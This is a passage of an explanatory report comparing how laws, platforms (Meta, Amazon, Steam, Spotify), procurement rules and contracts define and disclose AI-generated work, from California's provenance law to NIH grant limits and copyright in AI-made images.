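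Platforms can pass on a toolmaker's record with little effort, though. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for standard provenance data (records of a file's origin and changes) from January 2027 and show users what they find. It also bars them from knowingly removing that data. The duty to display covers content that AI generated or "substantially altered", a phrase the law doesn't define. Platforms will therefore have to decide which edits are substantial, such as whether removing a litter bin from a photo counts, a threshold that California avoided for toolmakers.

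Toolmakers' records can also be removed or faked. The committee's analysis notes that a screenshot can remove a watermark, and that running a genuine photograph through an AI system can give it a false one. China's ban on deleting and fabricating labels applies to users, so both acts are at least illegal there. California puts no comparable duty on photographers. It also doesn't require providers to monitor what licensees do with their models, although a provider that learns of an identifiable licensee's non-compliant version has 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice. From January 2027, sites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the disclosures, but people who already have such a model on their own computers can keep using it.

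California will also require cameras, phones and voice recorders to embed a record of the device and the time by default, where technically feasible. The rule covers devices that manufacturers first produce for sale in the state from 2028. If a photographer then used an AI tool to erase a bin from a picture, the file should show both that a camera took the picture and that AI altered it. This is more accurate than labelling the picture AI content, but the record has to survive every app and website the picture passes through.

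## Rules of online stores and social platforms

In 2024, Meta used records like these to decide which pictures on Instagram were AI-generated, and it labeled some real photographs "Made with AI."

Online stores and social platforms write their own definitions and can change them without a vote or a negotiation. They also apply the definitions themselves, so an author or photographer who disagrees with a decision can usually appeal only to the company that made it. These rules affect far more people than any union contract does. Instagram users saw an AI label on more than 330 million pieces of content over 29 days in October 2024, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*.

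### How real photographs got an AI label

Meta's labels grew out of a case about a video edited without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left it up. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule, because the rule covered only AI alterations. The Board recommended that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead people, which would not have included this clip.

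Meta introduced its "Made with AI" label in May 2024 and relied on signals that other companies' software writes into files. If a photographer used Photoshop's generative fill to cover a speck of dust, Photoshop recorded in the file's metadata that a generative model had supplied part of the picture. When she uploaded the file, Meta's systems read the record and added the label. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports tests by the photography site PetaPixel in which an edit to a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label.

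The metadata correctly recorded that AI had been used on the file, but Meta mistakenly treated this as proof that AI had made the picture. If the photographer had covered the same speck with an older retouching tool, the picture could have looked identical and carried no label.

In July 2024 Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) quotes Meta as admitting that the labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations". The change did little for photographers at first, because anyone who clicked still saw the old phrase, followed by an explanation that AI might have generated the image or only edited it, according to Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash*.

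PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reported a second change that September, which dealt with the actual problem. According to Meta, a post now carries "AI info" if the signals show that AI created the content. If they show that AI modified it, the information moves to the post's options menu, so the photographer with the speck no longer has a label under her name.

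But the picture from which the photographer erased a police officer at a demonstration also counts as "modified", so its notice goes into the menu too. Few people will find it there. In October 2024, Instagram users saw the "AI info" label more than a trillion times and clicked it or took some other action about 60 million times, roughly six times per 100,000 views. Those labels were visible on the posts, and a notice inside a menu probably gets even less attention. Meta had stopped exaggerating small edits by hiding the notices for nearly all edits, including the few that change what a picture means.

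### Realistic enough to need a label

Since 2 December 2026, Meta has required people to label photorealistic AI-generated images as well as realistic AI-generated video and audio. Before then, people did not have to label still images, although Meta's systems could do so. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* quotes Instagram's test, which is whether someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo". Cartoons and other clearly stylised work need no label, nor do minor AI edits such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction.

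This bases the rule on how the work appears to viewers instead of which tool made it, as the EU's definition of a deepfake does, and it should last longer than the 2024 version. Images from more convincing generators fall more clearly under the rule, while AI features in ordinary editing software make no difference as long as the edits stay minor.

The test still fits edited photographs badly. If a photographer removes a police officer from a picture of a demonstration, the result is still mostly a real photograph, so viewers who take it for one are nearly right. Removing a person isn't among Meta's examples of minor edits, and the photographer would be wise to add the label, but the wording doesn't clearly require it. The examples also depend more on how common an edit is than on how accurate it leaves the picture. A beauty filter can reshape a face, and the European Commission's guidelines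 require a mark when AI alters someone's body shape, yet Meta treats filters as minor edits.

In advertisements, Meta labels images that AI created or "significantly edited", and it counts a generated background as a significant edit. An advertisement showing a real handbag in front of an AI-generated beach therefore gets a label. In an unpaid post, the label would depend on whether the picture's metadata records it as created or modified by AI and whether viewers might mistake it for a photograph.

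Instagram has also changed how it labels accounts. Its original "AI creator" tag told visitors that an account regularly used AI creation tools, Social Media Today reported. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* (2026) reports that Instagram renamed the tag "AI-generated profile" in September and began restricting unlabelled profiles that feature AI-generated people. The narrower category is much better, because almost any professional account will regularly use AI as it spreads into editing software, but the difference between a real person and an invented one will remain.

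YouTube has used a similar test since March 2024. Creators must disclose realistic content that they generated or meaningfully altered, with or without AI, if a viewer could easily mistake it for a real person, place, scene or event. The rule doesn't cover animation, beauty filters or help with scripts and captions, so the writer with the page about hospital waiting lists could read the chatbot's sentences to a camera without disclosing anything. YouTube normally puts a notice in the video's description, and shows it on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as health and elections.

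Gamble notes in *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles* that YouTube may refuse payment for generic, repetitive or template-based content, including some videos with AI personas. That rule is about quality, so a person could break it without using AI. Snapchat took a blunter approach and stopped recommending "wholly AI-generated" videos in its Spotlight feed. Read literally, that wording would still allow it to recommend a video that opens with a few seconds of someone's own footage.

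### Who drafted first

A bookstore can't judge text by whether viewers would mistake it for a photograph, so Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* go by whether the author or a tool wrote the first draft. Authors must declare text that a tool drafted, however heavily they edited it, but not text that they drafted and a tool improved. The definition of AI-generated content still has the wording that Cader quoted in September 2023, so it has lasted through several generations of chatbots.

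Two authors can reach the same sentence by different routes:

| | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | She writes: "In the north they wait longest, this is due to three hospitals sharing a surgeon." | A chatbot writes: "Patients in the north wait longest because of staff shortages." |
| Revision | A chatbot corrects and smooths it | She replaces the vague reason with the real one |
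| Published sentence | "Patients in the north wait longest because three hospitals share one surgeon." | "Patients in the north wait longest because three hospitals share one surgeon." |
| Amazon's category | AI-assisted, no declaration | AI-generated, declaration required |

Both authors supplied the fact about the surgeon, and both used some of the chatbot's wording. Nobody could tell their cases apart by examining the finished book, so the rule depends entirely on what each author remembers and chooses to report.

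The second author's book might also count as AI-assisted. Amazon uses that category when an author used a tool to "brainstorm and generate ideas" and then created the text herself. If she read the chatbot's sentence, deleted it and wrote her own, she was arguably brainstorming. If she edited the sentence until almost nothing was left, it is still AI-generated. Amazon doesn't specify in its guidelines when heavy editing counts as writing a new sentence.

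Amazon's distinction is harder to apply when a draft passes back and forth. An author could dictate an hour of memories, have an AI agent turn the transcript into a chapter, rewrite the chapter and then have the agent revise it again. She supplied the memories and their order, but the agent wrote most of the prose. Amazon's phrase "the content yourself" could refer to the story or to the sentences, so it is unclear whether she made the content. Declaring the book as AI-generated is the safer reading, because most readers would probably want to know that a machine wrote the sentences.

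Amazon's guidelines set no minimum amount of AI content for disclosure. A novelist who wrote every word must still declare an AI-generated cover, and one who published before the rule must declare AI content if she edits and republishes the book. Machine translation always counts, even though Amazon offers authors its own AI translation service, Kindle Translate. The definition does not mention sound, so a human-written book with a synthetic narrator falls outside it. Amazon also sells audiobooks read by a "virtual voice".

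### What players see and hear

Valve, which runs Steam, the largest store for PC games, at first focused on ownership. In a letter reproduced by GameFromScratch, it refused a game with AI-generated art unless the developer could confirm owning the rights to all of the model's training data. Hardly any developer using a commercial image generator could have confirmed this.

In 2024 Valve stopped refusing games over AI content and instead required developers to describe two kinds of it. Valve's *Content Survey* defines pre-generated content as anything "created with the help of AI tools during development", such as art, code and sound. Live-generated content is what an AI system produces while someone plays, such as a character's improvised replies. Developers who use live-generated content must also explain which safeguards stop the system from producing illegal material.

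The phrase "with the help of" covers nearly everything once code editors suggest the next line as a programmer types. Valve revised its AI disclosure form in January 2026. GosuGamers quotes Valve's explanation that "many modern games development environments have AI-powered tools built into them" and that the form is not mainly about efficiency. Developers now have to declare AI content that ships with the game and is consumed by players, including artwork, sound, narrative and translation. GamingOnLinux (2026) adds that the form also covers marketing material on the store page, and that developers must still write a public statement about what they used. PC Gamer interprets the revision as excluding coding assistants and office work.

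Valve's revision is the clearest example so far of a rule-maker narrowing a definition because the tools had become common. It also left Valve with two versions of the definition, since its general documentation still listed code in March 2026.

Parker (2026), in *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers*, reports that House House, the studio behind *Big Walk*, confirmed in November 2026 that a language model had assisted with less than 0.1% of the game's code. Valve's 2024 wording has no minimum, so it would have required a declaration. The 2026 form seems not to require one, because players never read the code. The studio's confirmation still set off an argument over the game's place in an awards competition, so some people in the industry care about AI use that Valve considers irrelevant to customers.

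Some developers disclose more than the form requires. The makers of the *Tomb Raider* remake disclosed AI use on Steam but described the final content as human-crafted. The commentary *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* notes that the game needed no disclosure if that description is right. Players still reacted angrily. A cautious studio may therefore attract more criticism than one that reads the form closely and discloses nothing.

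European game unions want a wider definition than Valve's. The manifesto by IWGB Game Workers and its partners covers material that players never encounter, such as early concept art, reference images and preliminary translations. That makes sense for a union, because a concept artist loses the same work whether or not the AI sketches reach the finished game. The manifesto also attributes a decline in junior jobs to generative AI, and many juniors would learn in these early stages. Valve's definition suits a shop because its customers are buying the finished game.

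The two approaches conflict when players try to follow the unions' advice to support games made without generative AI, because Steam's form can't help them identify those games. A studio could generate hundreds of concept images, have an artist repaint the best one by hand and ship only her painting. If Valve counts that painting as human work, as seems likely from the form, the game's store page will look the same as that of a game made without AI.

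Figures on declared AI use also depend on the definition. In July 2025 the analysis firm Totally Human Media counted about 7,800 games on Steam with an AI disclosure, roughly 7% of the catalogue. About a fifth of the games released that year had one. Developers made those declarations under the older wording, so some may have used AI only for code. The count could fall under the new form even if developers use AI more.

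Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which runs a rival to Valve's store, thinks AI labels make no sense because nearly all future games will involve AI. He is probably right about labels that cover any use of AI. But players can still reasonably ask whether a person wrote the dialogue, and Valve's narrower question lets developers answer that even if all their programmers use AI.

### Songs with an AI part

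It is easier to separate the human and AI parts of a song than of a paragraph, because a voice, a drum part and a mix are often separate recordings. In September 2025 Spotify backed an industry standard for credits that can show whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. Artists supply the information through their labels or distributors, and Spotify promised not to demote songs whose credits disclose AI use for that reason. The French service Deezer instead uses its own detection software to tag tracks that are entirely AI-generated, and keeps them out of its automated recommendations. In January 2026 Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part".

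If a singer writes and performs a song and has AI generate the drums, bass and strings, Spotify's credits can describe that exactly. Deezer's tag should not apply, because the voice is hers. Bandcamp did not define "substantial part", so it is unclear whether its rules allow the song. AI made three of the four parts, but most listeners would identify the song by its tune, words and voice, which are all human. McClatchy's journalists had good reason to resist a similar word. A vague word does less damage in a store's policy than in a labour contract, since an artist can sell her song elsewhere, but she still can't know in advance whether a store will allow it.

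Credits are the most durable of these approaches because they don't require anyone to classify the whole song. But they only work if someone can identify the part AI produced, which is easy when a generator makes a finished song from one sentence and harder when an assistant suggests a few chords and rhymes. The categories of vocals, instruments and post-production also don't cover who wrote the tune or the lyrics.

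### The Human Authored mark

Another way to handle disclosure is to label the human work. The Authors Guild opened its "Human Authored" mark to American writers in January 2025, almost two years before the Canadian programme. An author may put the mark on a book if a person wrote all but a trivial amount of its text. Spelling and grammar tools are allowed. The mark applies to the text, so a book with an AI-generated cover can carry it, although Amazon would require a declaration for that cover.

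The Authors Guild does not condemn all AI use. Its *AI Best Practices for Authors* acknowledges that some writers already use generative AI, but not all of them qualify for the Guild's logo. The first author in the table above need not tell Amazon anything, but if a chatbot smoothed her whole book as it smoothed that sentence, much of the wording would be the chatbot's and she should not use the logo. Readers therefore can't assume that a book without an Amazon declaration would qualify.

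To use the logo, an author registers the book and signs a licence agreement declaring that it meets the standard. The Guild lists the book in a public database but doesn't examine the manuscript. Readers can look up a title to find out whether a publisher copied the logo without permission, but not whether the author lied.

The logo has more legal force than a line in a store's policy because it is a certification mark, a type of trademark that shows that goods meet its owner's standard. An author who breaks the agreement can lose her licence, and the Guild can sue someone who uses the logo without one. Under American law, a certification mark can also be cancelled if its owner doesn't control how people use it. The Guild could therefore lose the mark if it kept ignoring obvious abuse, though this doesn't address fraud that nobody notices.

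### Declaring AI use and getting caught

Nearly all these systems start from a declaration by the person with the most to gain from a convenient answer.

| Rule | Who decides first | Evidence available | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's book store | The author | Automated checks, human reviewers, readers' reports, and further information that Amazon can request | Amazon can reject or remove the book; the author can appeal |
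| Instagram and Facebook | The person posting, or Meta's systems | Mostly metadata in the file | The post loses recommendations until its owner adds a label or wins a review; repeat offenders lose them for the whole account |
| YouTube | The creator | The creator's answer and YouTube's own checks | YouTube can add a label, remove the video or suspend the creator from sharing advertising revenue |
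| Steam | The developer | Valve compares the answers with the game before release; players can report it later | Valve can require changes, but names no specific penalty for a missing declaration |
| Bandcamp | Bandcamp | Users' reports and its own judgement | Removal, on suspicion alone |
| Human Authored mark | The author | A signed declaration | Loss of the licence, and possible legal action |

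Meta gives creators the best incentives to label AI-generated work. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, quotes its promise to notify creators when it limits a post's reach. They can end the restriction by admitting that they used AI. KBY Technologies quotes Instagram's assurance that a label does not reduce a post's reach. Creators who forgot the label therefore lose little, but those who refuse to add it reach only their existing followers. Viewers may still choose to scroll past labelled pictures.

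Developers risk more by disclosing AI use on Steam, because the statement appears next to the purchase button. Plunkett (2026), in *Why Are Games Hiding Their Blatant AI Usage*, describes repeatedly installing strategy games that disclosed no AI and then finding Napoleonic officers with misplaced buttons and buildings that melted into each other. One critic's judgments by eye can't show how common undisclosed AI use is, but they do suggest that Valve's review before release misses cases that a player notices within minutes. Better image generators will stop making these errors, and players will then lose the evidence that Plunkett relied on.

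Amazon's guidelines require authors to tell Amazon about AI-generated content but don't mention telling readers. Authors therefore have little to lose by declaring it, which probably makes them more honest, but the declaration doesn't help buyers who want to avoid AI books.

Metadata catches honest users more easily than deceptive ones. A photographer who edits with mainstream software and uploads the file directly gives Meta a full record of her AI use, while a swindler can remove most of that record by taking a screenshot of a fake picture. KBY Technologies quotes Meta's acknowledgement that it is "not possible to label every AI-generated image, video, or audio". In *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes Instagram's warning that its systems "may not always get this right", and expects more false positives as enforcement expands. Instagram now warns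 users before they post if it finds AI signals in a file and, if possible, names the tool that added them. This is a sensible addition after the 2024 complaints, because photographers can see what their software recorded before their followers do.

Instagram has also begun to identify real photographs. According to Lacsina's *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?*, a new "Captured with a camera" label covers pictures that Instagram can verify, even after cropping or a change in brightness. For now, only pictures taken with Instagram's own camera qualify, which excludes most professional photographs, and Instagram warns that a post without the label isn't necessarily AI. If someone photographed an AI-generated picture on a screen, the label would be accurate even though the scene never existed.

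## Government purchasing, research grants and commercial contracts

An organisation that commissions work can ask about AI before signing a contract, which a store or social platform usually can't. It may want to know whether the supplier used AI to write its bid, whether AI will do the work, or whether the product is itself an AI system. For example, a health department might hire a consultancy to study hospital waiting lists and also buy software that predicts how long patients will wait. The study may be excellent even if a chatbot drafted the bid, but a study written by a chatbot may contain invented figures. The prediction software is an AI system regardless of who wrote the bid for it. A contract that uses one definition of AI for all three cases will probably cover too much or too little.

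### Britain's unscored questions

The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025), a notice to central government departments and their agencies, deals mainly with AI in bids. It lets suppliers use AI to write bids, compares this to hiring a bid writer, and accepts that it could help companies compete for more contracts. Departments can ask whether a supplier used AI or machine learning tools "to assist in any part of your tender submission". A supplier that answers yes gives details and confirms that it has checked the AI's work for accuracy. Another sample question covers AI in the products or services offered.

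Departments must not score the answers to these sample questions or consider them when assessing a bid. They may score other questions about AI that are relevant to the contract if the tender documents explain how the answers will be scored. The health department could give marks for a good plan to check AI-generated figures in the study, but not for writing the bid without AI.

The question about bids sets no minimum amount of AI use and doesn't exempt ordinary software, so a supplier whose word processor finished one sentence should probably answer yes. Soon nearly every honest supplier will answer yes, and departments will learn very little from the answers. This does limited harm, because suppliers lose no marks for their answers and have little reason to lie, but the same wording would be a bad basis for rejecting a bid.

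In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, Sanchez-Graells identified hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, as the main risk behind the notice. The explanation that language models cannot identify or correct their own errors has aged badly, since newer models often do both. Another concern has become more pressing, because a fluent bid used to be some evidence that a company understood the job and is now hardly any. To establish whether the supplier can do the work, the notice recommends site visits, presentations and follow-up questions, which are useful whoever wrote the bid. It also recommends giving departments more time to read a larger number of bids.

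Departments can also acquire AI in products they buy for other reasons. In the notice's example, a department wants video-conferencing software, and the supplier's version can transcribe and translate meetings. The notice advises the department to make sure that the supplier can't train AI on the meeting records without written approval, but leaves open whether these features make the software an AI product.

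### The American word-processor exemption

American federal policy focuses on AI as a product. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to most federal agencies but not to intelligence agencies or national security systems. The Department of Energy (2026) still cited it in a May 2026 letter to its contracting officers.

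The memorandum uses the Advancing American AI Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software established mainly to research, develop or implement AI, and systems with an integrated AI capability. The definition excludes ordinary commercial products with AI built in, such as word processing or map navigation software.

An agency decides whether a product is exempt by considering whether the public can readily buy it and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling is likely to be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI functions is likely to be covered.

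This is a better exemption than a fixed list of programs, because a product can lose it as its AI functions grow. But the result may depend on the customer, since one office could use a program to type letters while another uses it to generate them from prompts. An update could also add an AI agent after an agency has bought the software. The memorandum covers renewals as well as new contracts, so the agency can reconsider the product at renewal, though that may be years after the update.

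The memorandum doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses "incidentally", such as a tool it chose itself and the contract didn't require. This exclusion depends on who decided to use the tool, however much of the work the tool did. If the consultancy had a chatbot write the entire waiting-list study without being told to, the study would still fall outside the memorandum. Agencies must, however, consider whether a particular contract should require suppliers to disclose their use of AI. California has made that choice for all its departments. The State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* says solicitations and contracts must include standard wording that requires suppliers to disclose generative AI, and officials need the state's permission to change it.

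### The General Services Administration's clause

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, drafted a contract clause that went further, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause used the same statutory definition as the memorandum, so it included the exemption for common products. But it covered AI that contractors used in their work as well as AI that they supplied, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explained. The consultancy's chatbot could therefore have counted even though the department was buying only a report.

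Contractors objected that the draft clause was too broad, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA extended the comment period and delayed adding the clause to its contracts.

A revised draft followed on 17 June. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it applies only if a large language model will process government data, and it exempts AI that is in common commercial products or incidental to the purchase. The clause should apply if the consultancy loads the department's patient records into a chatbot, but probably not if it asks the chatbot to shorten a paragraph of its own. This distinction suits a rule about protecting data, but the department can't learn from it who wrote the study.

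The new draft is also narrower in a way that may not last. The clause would not apply if the waiting-time software processed the same patient records with a statistical model that isn't a language model, even though the risk to the patients could be identical.

A contractor would have to pass the clause's requirements on to the companies behind its AI system or obtain attestations from them. After a breach, the government could suspend the system and charge the contractor for removing it, up to a percentage of the contract's value that the contracting officer sets in advance. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several changes but asked for a clearer scope. It also called the duty to pass on requirements unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, possibly without the developer's knowledge.

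The General Services Administration's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) described the June proposal as a way to gather views before deciding on further action, such as formal rulemaking. Comments closed on 3 August. The draft shows where the agency wanted to draw the line in June, but it doesn't bind contractors.

### Permission in Australia

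Australia's model clauses focus on how suppliers do the work. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025) reports that the Commonwealth published them in March 2025. Agencies can choose whether to use them. Where they do, a seller must get the agency's approval before using AI to provide services. It must also check the output, keep detailed records and avoid any system the agency has banned.

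The approval clause is very broad. According to *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, by the law firm Mallesons, a consultant who uses AI for background research needs consent, and so does a software company that uses it to help with coding. The firm advises agencies to decide whether they want to approve each system or each use. If a consultancy has six AI tools and uses each for five kinds of task, approving each system requires six decisions and approving each use requires 30.

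The Digital Transformation Agency, which developed the clauses, also publishes a contract for buying AI systems, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs what to produce, whether that is a forecast, a piece of text, a suggestion or a decision. The definition has no exemption for common software. This matters little in a contract for an AI system, since both sides know what they are trading. In a contract for a waiting-list study, the same definition would cover the consultancy's spam filter. Mallesons reported that the agency was drafting separate clauses for software with built-in AI.

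Two other parts of the clauses need work. The seller has to ensure that the AI system's outputs are accurate, but Mallesons doubts that quality checks can achieve this and suggests checking the product that the agency receives. This is a better test because a false figure in the study does the same damage whether a model or a consultant put it there. The duty to hand over records lasts only while the seller is using AI for the contract, so if somebody finds a suspicious figure a year later, the agency may no longer have a right under the clause to see how it got there.

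| Rule | What it mainly asks | What counts as AI | Software with built-in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's sample question on bids | Did AI help to write the bid? | AI or machine learning tools that helped with any part | No exemption |
| M-25-22 | Is the agency buying AI? | Software built mainly for AI, or a system with AI integrated into it | Exempt if the public can readily buy it and it has substantial other uses |
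| GSA's June draft | Will AI process government data? | Large language models | Common commercial products are exempt |
| Australia's clauses for sellers, read with the template's definition | Will AI help to do the work? | Any machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs | No exemption |

### Can a supplier keep a promise to use no AI?

Some buyers would prefer to ban AI and avoid these distinctions. Australia's Department of Finance lets agencies that hire consultants and labour through its panels either consent to AI, in which case the supplier explains which systems it will use and how, or bar the supplier from using AI systems to deliver the services. In the private sector, HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) criticises a clause that lets a supplier choose its own tools without mentioning AI, and offers a version that restricts AI use.

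A consultant at a firm that has promised to use no AI might still have her email sorted by a machine-learning filter and see an AI summary above her search results. Her video-meeting software might transcribe a call with the department, and her word processor might suggest the end of a sentence in her report. Under the broad Australian definition, she has probably used four AI systems. A ban limited to generative AI would leave out the email filter but could still cover the search summary and the suggested phrase. The American exemption for common products would probably apply to all four.

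Almost no office can therefore comply with a bare ban that uses a broad definition. The firm could switch off some features, but not those in the department's own meeting software. Both sides may sign anyway and ignore the breach until they have a dispute. The department can then use the breach as a reason to end the contract. A careful bidder that refuses to sign may also lose to one that didn't read the clause.

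Narrower bans can work. A contract can name particular systems, as Australian agencies do with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and an auditor can check a firm's computers for them. A contract can also forbid the supplier to enter the client's information into any AI tool that the client hasn't approved. Or it can reserve specific tasks for people, such as choosing the study's method, interviewing the doctors and writing the conclusions. A ban on using AI for specific tasks is the hardest of these to check, but the consultant knows what she has promised.

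Private contracts have similar problems defining AI. The model addendum in Business Law Today (2024) defines an AI system as the contractor's "proprietary technological system" that generates content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. This suits a company selling its own software, but if a consulting contract used the same definition, a consultant could argue that it doesn't cover a chatbot she rents from another company. The law firm EM Law (2026) warns of disputes when conventional software includes an AI feature, such as a platform that collects customers' messages and also drafts replies. A clause that lists functions, such as drafting replies, avoids an argument about whether the whole platform is AI.

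Older contracts are harder to apply to software that acts by itself. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* explains that suppliers usually sold AI as a subscription and left customers responsible for how they used it, which made sense when people made all the important decisions. If the software sends replies that nobody on the customer's staff has read, the customer is still responsible for them.

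### "Substantially developed by AI"

Research funders care about who had the ideas as well as who wrote the text. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, published a notice called *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. Under the notice, NIH does not regard an application as the applicant's original ideas if the application, or any section of it, was "substantially developed by AI". The rule applies to applications due on or after 25 September 2025.

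The notice gives no percentage or test for "substantially". The NIH accepts that AI can help with limited parts of an application, and says that it uses detection technology to find applications that rely on it too heavily. But however accurate detection software is, it estimates who wrote the sentences, while the rule is about ideas. The software is more likely to flag a scientist who spent ten years developing a hypothesis and had a chatbot turn her notes into prose than one who took a hypothesis from a chatbot and wrote the application by hand, even though the first scientist has a stronger claim to originality. This mismatch will grow as models get better at proposing research.

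The same notice limits each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year, including renewals, resubmissions and revisions, with exceptions for training and conference grants. The NIH said some scientists had submitted large numbers of applications, possibly with AI, and one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. If three reviewers read each application, 40 applications require 120 reviews.

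The cap is cruder than the ban on AI-developed applications but much easier to enforce. The NIH only has to count applications, so the cap will work even if nobody can distinguish an AI-written application from a human one. It also penalises some scientists who write everything themselves, and anyone who jointly leads many team projects, because jointly led applications count towards the cap.

If the NIH detects AI after it has awarded a grant, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity as possible misconduct. It can also refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. Losing the money is probably the more realistic threat, because federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Letting a chatbot draft a section isn't obviously any of these, though invented references or copied passages could be. In 2023 the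 National Science Foundation, another large American funder, only encouraged applicants to describe their use of generative AI.

### What authors and producers promise

Book contracts had terms that could cover AI-generated text long before publishers wrote clauses specifically about it. In a typical contract, the author warrants (formally promises) that the work is original and that she is its sole author and owner. If the promise is false, the publisher can usually reject the manuscript or cancel the contract and ask for its advance back.

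"Original" can mean that the author didn't copy the text, or that the text came from her. A chatbot's paragraph might meet the first meaning but not the second. The Authors Guild therefore advises writers to tell their publishers about AI-generated text, since otherwise they may break a promise they made without thinking of AI. A promise of sole ownership is also risky, because the chatbot's sentences may have no owner. An ordinary warranty sets no minimum amount of generated text that would breach it, so neither the author nor the publisher knows whether three generated sentences in a 300-page book matter. A clause that permitted AI for spelling checks and research, but required consent for generated text, would be fairer to both. The Guild also proposes clauses that would require the publisher to get the author's consent before using an AI narrator, translator or cover image.

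Film and television companies need to own what they release, and Netflix's 2025 guidance to its production partners shows how this affects a definition. Producers have to tell Netflix about any planned use of generative AI. Telling it is generally enough if the use meets several conditions:

- the output doesn't copy identifiable features of material the production doesn't own
- the tool doesn't store the production's data or train on it, and runs in a secure environment where possible
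- the material is temporary and won't appear in the finished programme
- the AI doesn't replace actors' performances or other union-covered work without consent

Otherwise the producer needs to raise the matter with Netflix and may need written approval. A designer could generate a picture of a futuristic kitchen to show the director the mood they have in mind, but if the same picture hangs on the wall of the set, it becomes part of the programme. Netflix treats a background item that nobody notices as a smaller risk than one that matters to the story.

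The condition about temporary material should survive better tools because it depends on where the picture ends up, not how good it is. It does less to protect designers' jobs, for the same reason that game unions worry about AI concept art.

### Assigning a copyright that doesn't exist

Suppose an American restaurant chain pays a design agency $30,000 for a cartoon mascot. The contract assigns the chain "all copyright in the deliverables". The agency's designer types one prompt, chooses the best of four pictures and sends it over without mentioning AI. Six months later, a rival prints the same mascot on its menus.

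The picture probably has no copyright in the United States, because no person determined its expression. The agency's signed assignment therefore transfers no copyright. The AI company can't provide one either. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign its rights in the output to the user, "if any". The chain can't use copyright to stop its rival, but it may be able to rely on trademark law if customers associate the mascot with its restaurants.

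Whether it can recover money from the agency depends on the wording of the promise that came with the assignment.

| What the agency promised | Did it break the promise? |
|---|---|
| It transfers whatever rights it has | No, since it had none to transfer |
| The mascot doesn't infringe anyone's rights | Probably not, unless the picture resembles an existing character |
| The mascot is original | Arguable, for the same reason as in a book contract |
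| It owns the copyright in the mascot and can transfer it | Yes |

Many contracts also include an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses if someone else sues it. That doesn't help here because nobody is suing the chain. The chain wants to sue others but has no exclusive rights to enforce. Even under the strongest promise, it would have to show how much more an exclusive mascot was worth than one anybody can copy, and the difference might be more or less than $30,000.

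If the designer had used the AI picture as a sketch and drawn the mascot herself with her own changes, copyright would cover what she added, and the assignment would transfer it. In Britain, the 1988 rule on computer-generated works might give the agency a copyright in the original picture, so a contract that fails in New York could work in London.

The chain could have avoided the problem by requiring the agency to list AI-generated elements before payment and to have a person draw anything the chain needed to own exclusively. For a picture that will be on social media for a week, the chain may reasonably prefer a cheaper image without copyright, as long as it doesn't pay for rights it isn't getting.

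### What buyers and suppliers have fought about

The best-known disputes over AI in public contracts have been about errors, and resolving them didn't require a definition of AI-generated work. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department. An academic had found that the report cited publications that didn't exist, and a corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI model. The references were wrong whether or not AI wrote them, so nobody had to decide how much of the report it had written.

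American bid protests, in which a losing company challenges the award of a contract, have followed the same pattern. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which decides many of these protests, dismissed one in which a company called Oready had cited nonexistent decisions, a fault that was again plain from the document itself.

A buyer can prove in minutes that a reference is false. To enforce a ban on AI-written work, the buyer has to prove how the report was made and that the contract prohibited it, and few will bother if the report is good. Buyers could have more reason to pursue a claim when they need something besides accuracy, such as ownership of a mascot or a scientist's own ideas, because even a flawless AI product would not give them what they paid for.

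## How anyone can prove that AI was used

A buyer who suspects that a chatbot wrote a report can look for evidence in the text itself, in marks the AI provider put there, in drafts and logs, and in the supplier's signed statement. Only the drafts and logs can show who did what, and often nobody has kept them.

### Detectors

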